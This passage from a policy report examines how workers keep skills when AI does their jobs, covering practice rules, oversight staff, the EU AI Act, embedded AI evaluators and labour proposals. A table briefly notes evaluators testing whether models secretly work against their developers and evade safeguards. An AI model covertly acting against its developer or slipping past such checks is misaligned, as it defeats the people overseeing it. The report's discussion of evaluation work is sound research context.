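The exponent is three, not four, because the new training arrives in time for the fourth period. The organisation must therefore start with 37% more skill than it needs. If training took eight periods, it would have to start with 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.1, times the skill it needs.

Resignations also increase the reserve needed. If 8% of staff leave each period and those who leave have average skills, the organisation keeps 0.9 × 0.92 = 82.8% of its skill each period. The starting reserve for a four-period wait rises to 1 ÷ 0.828³, or about 1.76. Retaining staff and keeping them in practice are partly interchangeable, so an employer can compare the cost of each.

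Regular training reduces the reserve an employer needs. If courses already under way add 0.1 each period, they exactly replace the 10% loss, so a starting level of 1 is enough. Doing the job by hand during the failure may also restore some skill. An employer that can safely stop work, as the FAA does when it delays flights, may need hardly any reserve.

### Which workers get the practice

Gan and Gan leave out workers' choices. People who can change jobs have a reason to care about practice, because an endoscopist who can work only with one hospital's software is worth less to other employers than one who can work with or without it. Singh and colleagues include this incentive in a two-period model in which an employer divides work between people and an AI system that does it better. Giving people more work reduces output now but improves their skills for later.

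Suppose AI handles 90 of every 100 cases correctly, a senior reviewer 85 and a junior one 50. An employer that gave 100 cases to the junior reviewer instead of the AI would get 40 fewer correct results, compared with five fewer if the senior reviewer handled them.

If neither reviewer can leave, the employer's only reason to have them practice is that the AI might fail. In the model, the employer then gives most of the practice to the less skilled one, despite the lost output, because each hour improves that reviewer more and the senior reviewer is already able to take over.

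If both reviewers can leave, the employer also has to compete for them. Singh and colleagues assume that standard pay scales prevent it from offering more money, so it offers work that builds skill. This work appeals most to the senior reviewer, because the labour market pays more for extra skill near the top of the range, and the employer loses little by offering it. Among workers the AI outperforms, practice can therefore shift from the least skilled to the most skilled.

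Competition between employers can increase or reduce the total amount of practice workers get. If workers give practice little weight when choosing a job, employers provide less of it than they would if nobody could leave, because rivals who hire those workers get part of the benefit, much as Becker argued about general training. Competition can push employers to provide more if workers care a great deal about practice. One employer may also invest in skills while another hires the workers it trained.

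In the model, people learn most from an AI system that usually works but sometimes fails, so employers may give them the most practice when the AI is moderately reliable. Employers have little reason to keep anyone ready if the AI almost never fails.

The shift towards senior staff is worrying in a safety-critical service, because safety depends on whoever is on duty when the software fails, and that may be a junior member of staff. An employer competing for its best people could have a high average level of skill and still have shifts on which nobody can manage without the software. A practice requirement for every licence holder would prevent this.

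Singh and colleagues prove their results mathematically but do not test them on real workplaces. Their assumptions fit public hospitals fairly well, since pay scales there are fixed and doctors can change employers. The fit is poor for air traffic controllers, because a controller who gets too little practice can hardly threaten to work for someone else.

### Ways to keep people in practice

Hospitals could schedule sessions with the software turned off, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose the same for trainees. But the Polish endoscopists were already working without the software nearly half the time, and their detection rate still fell. If that fall was real, time without the software is not enough. The endoscopists may also have needed feedback on what they were missing.

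These sessions can also leave adenomas undetected. Suppose an endoscopist does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and turns the software off for 100 of them. A meta-analysis of 20 trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that software raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, the endoscopist would find adenomas in about eight fewer of those 100 patients. If the practice prevented a six-point fall in unaided detection, the software would have to be unavailable for another 135 colonoscopies a year for the practice to make up for those eight patients (135 × 6% ≈ 8), and few hospitals should expect it to fail that often.

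If the software adds less than the trials suggest, patients lose less when endoscopists practise without it. It made no difference to experienced endoscopists in Norway, and if that is typical, they can practise without it and their patients will be no worse off. The value of finding the extra adenomas is also uncertain. Many are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces cases of bowel cancer or deaths from it.

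An option with fewer drawbacks is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the software's answer. Singh and colleagues list this among methods institutions already use, along with requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to AI. The worker practises on every case, and the patient still benefits from the software. This approach suits a radiologist reading a still image, but it is harder in a live colonoscopy, where the view has changed by the time the endoscopist has decided. The software could, however, delay its marks by a few seconds.

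Instructors can use simulators to present rare problems without putting patients at risk. Gan and Gan cite a review which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Endoscopists could practise detection on recorded colonoscopies and check their findings against an expert's. But a simulator contains only the cases its designers chose. Software often fails because the work has changed, so a failure may bring cases that staff have not practised.

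Rules that require a minimum amount of practice are easy to enforce because an inspector can count landings or shifts. They also protect practice time from managers who would rather use it for production. But they measure only the amount of practice, so three smooth landings in good weather count as much as three difficult ones. A low minimum may do harm if airlines treat it as proof that their pilots are ready.

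Only a test without the aid shows whether people can still do the job unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. A single overall detection rate would hide a decline in unaided performance, because most colonoscopies would use AI. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* recommends that endoscopists first become competent without AI and that hospitals then monitor performance continuously.

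Ordinary hospital records contain too few cases to reveal a decline in one doctor's detection rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies by that doctor before the fall and 820 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. A prepared test is much more efficient because the examiners know where every growth is. Gan and Gan recommend scoring it for false alarms as well as misses, since someone who flags everything would otherwise get full marks. By their calculation, a test with 100 cases that contain errors and 100 that do not can identify only large differences in skill, such as between someone who catches half of all errors and someone who catches 90%. It would not be enough to detect the loss from a single period in the illustration.

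The same cases can also test the software. If its score falls on new cases, it may have stopped working properly without anyone noticing, and the hospital may already be relying on its endoscopists' unaided skill.

Gan and Gan propose combining a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. Reactor operators already have this combination. In colonoscopy, it would make sense to start with the test. If experienced endoscopists pass comfortably, as the Norwegian and Japanese results suggest many would, a hospital can leave the software on for their patients and save simulator time for those who do not. Trainees need unaided work whatever the test shows, because they are still acquiring the skill.

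If endoscopists spend 5% of their hours on tests and simulators, a department that used to need 20 of them will need 21. A department already short of doctors will be tempted to cancel the practice first, because patients notice a longer waiting list long before they notice a loss of skill.

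## People employed to oversee AI systems

Endoscopists and pilots still do their work themselves, with help from software. Employers are now also hiring oversight staff whose only job is to check what an AI system has done, answer its questions or stop it. Some watch systems that rarely go wrong, and they learn little they could use in another job. Others test the most advanced AI models, and the companies whose models they test often want to hire them.

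### The new jobs

Remote assistants help driverless cars when the software cannot determine with confidence what to do. The car sends a request, such as to confirm whether a lane is closed, and the assistant checks the camera images and responds. Assistants seldom steer the car themselves. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Waymo has published no turnover figure for these workers.

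In management research, the span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI and ask how many agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. For robotaxis, the number depends on how many cars need help at the busiest times. In a fleet of 3,000 cars with 70 assistants, 30 assistants are busy if 1% of the cars need help at once. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and 5% of the cars need help, 150 requests arrive together. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent a surge of requests during a blackout and some blocked traffic while they waited.

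Reviewers check decisions that software has proposed about benefits, insurance claims or jobs. American states increasingly require them, according to *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026). Washington now requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit, while Texas bars insurers from using algorithms to deny benefits. Kentucky requires human review of some public-sector decisions, depending on the risk. Most reviewers are doctors, caseworkers or managers with other duties. Official American job statistics have no separate category for them, so there are no national figures for their number, pay or turnover.

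Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model works against its developer's intentions. The best known, the Berkeley nonprofit METR, had only 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of a Business Insider interview. Governments employ similar specialists at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). None of the three organizations publishes an attrition rate.

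### Watching for rare errors

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on sustained attention to find out why radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step every second, or occasionally two, and pressed a key when they saw a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. When Mackworth let them rest every other half-hour, they did not get worse.

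People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, because they stop looking sooner. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

A reviewer of AI decisions may rarely encounter an error. Someone who checks 200 decisions a day for 220 days sees 44,000 a year. If the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, 44 of them are errors. If its error rate falls tenfold, only about four are errors, which is too few for the employer to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one who was lucky. The reviewer then gets no credit for careful work but may lose their career over a single missed error.

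Overseeing AI systems also teaches workers little. Caseworkers used to learn from each claim they investigated, but they get far less practice at reaching conclusions when they approve the software's instead. Singh and colleagues argue that this lack of learning is a reason to leave. Employers have published so little about who leaves that the evidence on resignations is much weaker than the evidence on attention.

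Uber's test cars are the best-known case of this kind of monitoring failing. In March 2018 one of them, driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not brake in time. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver, who was there to take over, had been looking away from the road for about a third of the trip, mostly at a phone. Some months earlier Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars. One crash can't show how common such inattention was, but Uber had given a single person a task that laboratory volunteers do badly within an hour.

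Employers can make the job easier to do well. Alternating half-hours of watching with other work would help, although it takes two people to cover each screen. Employers could also plant known errors among the decisions being reviewed. Four a day among 200 real decisions would take about 2% of a reviewer's time and provide 880 test cases a year, enough to measure how careful each reviewer is and to give them feedback. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to tell them apart.

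### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed general legal rules on these jobs. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, public benefits, health-insurance pricing and border control.

Article 14 requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. When a system identifies someone from a distance by face or another physical trait, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border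 work.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. An organisation that fails to do this can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not say how overseers should stay competent. A reactor operator has to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter and pass a test every year, but an AI overseer could train once and then approve the software's output for a decade. The Act also sets no minimum time per decision or maximum number of systems per person. One reason to leave these details out is that a rule that suits border checks would not suit recruitment. But the regulated organisation then decides what "necessary" means, and it has a financial incentive to set a low standard.

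These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as hiring and benefits software, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives employers more time to train people, but it also removes their most immediate reason to start.

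### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No American law yet requires an AI company to admit inspectors, but two companies have let some in voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026), Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance,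 such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
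| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks, and no publishing about unreleased models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the contract provides. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings, including those about unreleased models that it can't discuss in public, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

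Apollo Research agreed to the pilot described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) on the condition that it could explain the limits of its work. According to Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot use what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

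Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Von Arx's objection is serious because an evaluator who sees only what was requested can't easily find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

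The new terms are still better than those of a few months earlier. In June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. But wide access for evaluators does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that report, not only information in the categories listed in its October announcement. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers.

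Such redactions also affect who will want the job, because researchers build careers on work that others can read and check. An evaluator who spends four months on a finding and then can't publish the evidence has less to show for it than a colleague who studied a public model.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the October announcement, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic could end this arrangement, whereas a nuclear plant cannot dismiss its resident inspector, and evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to avoid offending it. The right to publish without a veto partly offsets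 this, since ending the arrangement after a critical report would look bad.

### Competing with laboratory pay

METR pays far more than most nonprofits. By August 2026 it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. In September, *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile post by a security specialist, noted an opening for a forensic investigator at $402,048 to $578,583. OpenAI offered $555,000 for its head of preparedness, a senior safety job, in December 2025. METR can therefore match a laboratory's salary, but OpenAI's offer also included shares.

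Those shares can be worth more than the salary. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the most generous form of pay that laboratories offer, which an evaluator's employer would have to replace with cash.

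Government pay is much further behind. Britain's institute has advertised its most senior technical posts at up to £145,000, or roughly $190,000, and most American federal salaries top out just below $200,000. Someone who could earn $500,000 at METR gives up about $300,000 a year to work for either. Public institutes can offer influence and, sometimes, access to classified information. These may attract people for a few years but are unlikely to keep many for a career.

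The few known departures fit this picture. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. By April 2026 the institute was reportedly about to get another director, Chris Fall, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Beth Barnes moved the other way, leaving OpenAI in 2022 to found METR. A laboratory can also try to buy a whole organisation. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

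Barnes says METR can already raise the money it needs and would like to be many times larger, but can't find enough people. Higher pay at METR would attract some staff from laboratories and some from government institutes, but hiring from the institutes wouldn't increase the total number of evaluators. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports the same shortage among the organisations that would carry out legally required audits. Illinois passed an audit law in July 2026, and a stricter Massachusetts bill would require an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months.

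Apollo's pilot gives a rough idea of how many people that would take. Six evaluators need four months to examine four claims at one company, so repeating an evaluation of that size every four months would occupy all six year-round. Five companies would need 30 people, nearly as many as METR employed in August. The bill also requires yearly compliance audits, which would need more people. An evaluation under the law might be smaller than Apollo's, but one that took much less effort would probably find less.

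Placing evaluators inside laboratories may make them harder to keep. They spend months beside people who earn more, and the laboratory has time to assess their work. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods, which can delay a move from evaluator to employee. A long cooling-off period protects independence, but it may also deter good candidates who want to keep the option of a laboratory job. Evaluation work is what Becker called general training, because it teaches skills that other employers value, and the best recruits know this.

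### When review is only a formality

Critics of human review argue that it can protect the company more than the public. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whom Khan cites, calls the overseer a "moral crumple zone" because an overseer can absorb the blame for a system they hardly controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been inattentive, but had not designed the software or chosen to work alone.

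Review can become nominal when there is too much to review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor can't read a patient's file in that time. Three minutes per claim would have taken 15,000 hours instead of 100, or about 44 doctors working full time for those two months. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

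Public services have had similar trouble. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. They had little time and worried about how their supervisors would react, though the low rate might also mean that the software was usually right.

Employers can satisfy some laws and bills on human review without giving the reviewer any power. Khan describes bills that excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the result, even if that person only glanced at it. Virginia requires only "human involvement" in certain criminal-justice decisions.

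Other proposals would give reviewers the authority to overrule AI systems. A federal bill, the Right to Override Act, would let healthcare workers reject software's advice when their professional judgement differs. A California bill would let people who work on critical infrastructure overrule an AI model without interference. An earlier draft of the California bill also banned performance targets that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Dropping that ban weakened the bill considerably, because workers who have to clear, say, 60 cases an hour will rarely override the model even if they are allowed to.

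A separate California bill, on employment decisions, would require the reviewer to gather independent evidence about a worker before an employer acts on an algorithm's recommendation. This slows the decision but makes the reviewer's job better, because investigating each case maintains the skill needed to notice when the software is wrong and gives the reviewer experience to show the next employer.

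The risk that reviewers will be blamed for an AI system's errors needs a different remedy. A third California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, but complete protection might remove one reason for them to check the system's output carefully. A narrower rule could protect reviewers unless their employer can show that the reviewers had the time, training and authority to catch the error. Employers would then have to record how many cases each reviewer handled and how long each case took, and inspectors could use the same records to check whether the cases were really being reviewed.

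## Labour-policy proposals for the AI era

The state bills on AI reviewers are part of a larger set of American proposals on AI and jobs. In 2026 think tanks, unions, members of Congress and the AI companies themselves published plans to slow automation, retrain workers or replace lost income. Most of these plans are meant for people whose jobs disappear. Hospitals and control rooms, however, risk losing workers they still need, and some of the plans would make that problem worse.

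### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

*Getting to all-of-the-above*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank Brookings, sorts labour-policy proposals into four types. Brakes slow the automation of jobs without discouraging AI in general. Steers push workers towards less vulnerable occupations, or employers towards uses of AI that improve jobs. Buffers reduce the harm to people who lose work. Shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter week or public ownership of AI wealth.

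| Type | Example | Likely effect on a safety-critical job |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | A law requiring a human driver | Keeps the post but doesn't fill it |
| Steer | Publicly funded nurse training | Adds staff once they qualify |
| Buffer | Longer unemployment benefits | Small while the job lasts |
| Shift | A four-day week | Makes the job more attractive but requires more people |

A four-day week would make any service with fixed posts harder to staff. In the earlier nuclear example, a post filled day and night needs 5.5 operators, each paid for 2,080 hours a year and available for 1,600. On a 32-hour week, paid hours fall to 1,664. If leave and training still take 480 of those, each operator covers 1,184 hours and the post needs 7.4 people. Cutting the week by 20% therefore requires 35% more licensed operators. More people might stay if their hours were shorter, but the plant would have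 to start training the extra operators long before it changed the schedule.

Brookings notes that just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and that the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. But controllers, train drivers and many nurses have strong unions, so they can bargain over automation in ways that most office workers cannot.

### Reserving care work for people

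In *A people-first vision for the future of work*, Friedler, Booth and colleagues (2026) argue that people should do the jobs that build human relationships, such as teaching and care. They propose licences and minimum-staffing rules to protect and expand these professions. Congress could add minimum staffing levels for some industries to the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal law on wages and hours, and the Labor Department could enforce them. Joint bodies of government, employers and unions would identify other jobs that need minimum staffing.

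Friedler and colleagues cite air traffic control and nuclear plants as precedents. The nuclear precedent is sound, but the FAA has only a target that it sets itself. Both precedents also rest on safety, and a regulator can relax a safety rule when a better machine becomes available, as the NRC did for new reactors. Friedler and colleagues would keep people in care work even if machines could do it. That could let care workers count on their jobs for longer than a safety rule would, provided that voters keep supporting and funding the policy. The proposal would cover the cost from the proceeds of the AI economy, but it names no tax.

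Friedler and colleagues accept that a minimum creates posts but doesn't guarantee that people will want them. Their example is a software engineer who could retrain as a maths teacher but went into technology for the income, prestige and autonomy. They conclude that retraining would have to come with higher salaries, adequate staffing and more professional freedom.

In 2025 Illinois barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, according to Brookings, and legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced similar bills. Such laws don't protect the number of people in a role. If software took over enough of the work around therapy sessions, a clinic could go from ten therapists to three and still comply.

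Unions are also asking to help design workplace software. At a meeting in Cleveland organised by the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, utility workers described a system that sent them on inefficient routes down unsafe streets. Friedler and colleagues contrast this system with an app that makes it easier to report missing supplies, which hotel room attendants in the union UNITE HERE designed with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. Involving workers in design in this way costs little and could remove one reason they leave, though nobody has measured its effect on attrition.

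### How long to require a human driver

In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety drivers in heavy self-driving trucks for at least five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sponsored the bill, while technology companies and business groups opposed it.

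A later bill, AB 33, would have required a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle delivering goods to a home, or to a business for its own use or for retail sale. Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry's office (2025) listed the Teamsters and the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters. The bill passed the Assembly, but CalMatters' *AB 33* (2025) shows it on the Senate's inactive file from September 2025. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

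California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let companies apply to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks. By August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to receive testing permits (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The Teamsters sued the department that month. The R Street Institute calls the lawsuit obstructionist in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026). The industry says driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a driver shortage, while critics say they are dangerous and will destroy jobs (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

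The Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 7*, enacted over the governor's veto, required a qualified driver in autonomous trucks over 62,000 pounds until 31 July 2026. The requirement has lapsed unless legislators adopted a 2025 proposal to move the end date to 2031 (LegiPlex, 2025).

Unlike a Kentucky-style rule, which expires if nobody acts, the operator requirement in AB 33 would have stayed in place by default. AB 33 called for a state report by January 2031 or five years after testing began, whichever came later, followed by a legislative hearing. Companies could not have received a permit to run without an operator until at least a year after the hearing, and only if legislators passed another law. If testing had begun with the permits of August 2026, the requirement would have lasted until at least August 2032.

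The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to train. In the career-horizon example, three years of training cost $57,000 in present value, and the job then paid a premium of $30,000 a year. Two years of that premium have a present value of about $51,000, and three years about $74,000, so a mandate has to last about six years from the start of training for the trainee to break even. AB 33's mandate would have lasted just long enough. Kentucky's two-year mandate would have ended before the trainee qualified, although truck drivers train much faster.

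If a mandate for human operators outlasts the need for them, freight customers pay for the operator's wage and for the truck's idle time. AB 33 would have required the operator to meet federal driver qualifications, so the federal limit of 11 hours' driving in a shift would probably have applied too, even though the operator would be watching the truck drive itself. A truck able to run for 20 hours would then stand idle for nine of them unless the company paid for a relief driver.

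The report required by AB 33 had to cover both safety and employment, so officials could have recommended keeping operators in trucks even if they considered the trucks safe without them. Protecting drivers' incomes is a reasonable aim, but severance is a cheaper way to do that, as it was for the railway firemen.

### Subsidies for employers who keep staff

Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in June, with different measures for different levels of unemployment. Its recommendations even at about 5% unemployment include a multi-year tax credit for companies that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into "substantially different roles". Anthropic concedes that such subsidies can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud.

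This credit has the wrong condition for safety-critical jobs. A hospital that used AI and kept its nurses at the bedside would get nothing, while one that moved them to other work might qualify. Many of the employers, including the FAA, the NRC and nonprofit hospitals, also pay no income tax, so a credit is worthless to them unless the government pays it out in cash. A grant for each person who passes a regular test of doing the work unaided would be better, because it would pay employers for keeping people who have the skills rather than for headcount.

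Any such subsidy would also pay for some jobs that were never at risk, much as the FAA's retention payment is open to controllers who already planned to stay. The money goes to the employer, but in most of these services the worker decides whether to leave. It affects that decision only if the employer passes it on as higher pay, better shifts or a promise of future work.

New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers with automation, or denying those companies subsidies. Employers would bear the cost instead of taxpayers. But a tax on replacing workers would not give those who want to quit, such as tired nurses, a reason to stay.

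OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, released in April 2026, is less specific. Its ideas include expanding jobs in care and education and making benefits portable between employers. The company calls the ideas "early and exploratory", and by June it had received more than 400 responses. Portable benefits would help most workers, but they would also make benefits such as the controllers' early pension a weaker reason to stay in a hard public job.

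Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* points out that OpenAI has a large financial interest in the economy adopting AI. Anthropic has the same interest. Both companies favour paying people to adjust over preventing automation, which also suits their business. However, Anthropic says it would support rules that slow displacement if unemployment reached around 10%.

### Training in return for service

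Public money for training has the widest support. In September 2026, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, listed the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers among the bill's backers. The bill would tax large technology companies and spend the money on job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. It lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

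A government that pays for training can require a period of service in return. The federal Nurse Corps repays 60% of a nurse's qualifying student debt for two years' work at a facility with a critical shortage, and can repay another 25% for a third year. A nurse who owes $40,000 would receive $24,000 for the first two years and could receive $10,000 for the third. This deals with Becker's problem of general training, because the public gets two or three years of service before the nurse can take the skill elsewhere.

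In 2009 Till Bärnighausen and David Bloom reviewed studies of such schemes in health care. Participants were more likely than other health workers to be working in underserved areas years later, though less likely to have stayed at their first placement. But people who sign up may already be willing to work in such places, and none of the studies could rule that out. Requiring people to stay can also harm the service itself, because a hospital whose nurses can't leave for two years has less reason to improve the conditions that make them want to leave.

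If automation removes the job before a trainee completes the required service, the contract should waive both the remaining service and any repayment, as PG&E's retention agreement did for workers the company laid off. Without this clause, a trainee could owe money for a qualification that no employer wants. The public would lose part of what it spent, which is fair because the government asked people to train.

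Easier licensing might bring people into these jobs faster. Anthropic wants the federal government to reward states that recognise one another's licences or shorten the path to a qualification, while keeping the rules on what licensed workers may do and who supervises them. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* (2025) proposes loosening only the requirements unrelated to health or safety, which leaves little to loosen in the jobs considered here. Recognising other states' licences would help nurses move to states with shortages, but it would not create more nurses, and it would not affect controllers and reactor operators, who already hold federal qualifications.

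### Guarantees if the job disappears

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance raised employment enough to cover its cost, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. The American scheme was for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade. It replaced half the lost wages for up to two years, but paid no more than $10,000 in total and excluded anyone whose new job paid over $50,000. A controller who went from $148,000 to $90,000 would have received nothing. A scheme meant to reassure people in skilled jobs would need much higher limits.

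An employer could instead guarantee another post at similar pay, as some railways had to do for firemen. The guarantee costs almost nothing unless the job disappears, so an employer that believes its own assurances about the job's future can afford to offer it. Applicants should be wary of one that refuses. The guarantee is more credible from a large organisation with other vacancies than from a company with a single plant.

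Government could make a similar promise to a whole occupation, with funding from taxpayers or from the companies whose software replaces the workers. The promise would need a clear test of when a job has been automated, or people dismissed for other reasons would claim too. It would also have to cover occupations that shrink without disappearing. Otherwise an employer could keep one operator out of ten and argue that the occupation still exists.

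### Income support and the night shift

General income support might make it easier to leave a hard job. Unemployment insurance carries less of this risk because people who resign without good cause normally can't claim it. Senator Ron Wyden's October 2026 bill would extend benefits from the current maximum of 26 weeks to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A nurse who quits because of night shifts would gain little from the extension.

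An unconditional payment is different, because people receive it whether they work or not. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested universal basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, according to Fortune (2026). The best American evidence comes from a trial, partly funded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. In the first results, from 2024, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 2 percentage points and average work by about 1.3 hours a week.

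If 1,000 nurses on 36-hour weeks each worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, their hospital would need another 36 nurses. That is fewer than a hospital loses in an ordinary year, but the need would add to the existing shortage.

The trial may be a poor guide to these jobs. The payment raised participants' household income by about 40%, but $12,000 is only 14% of a typical nurse's salary, so a nurse might respond less. But few people give up a career for money that stops after three years, so a permanent payment could have a larger effect. Participants also worked for many employers, so no hospital lost several people at once or had to raise pay to replace them. In a shift job, people would probably first give up overtime and nights, which managers already struggle to cover.

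Losing some of those hours might be useful, because an employer that can no longer count on financial pressure to fill the night shift has to pay more for it or make it less exhausting. But a public hospital with a fixed pay scale can't respond quickly, and patients would be worse off until it did.

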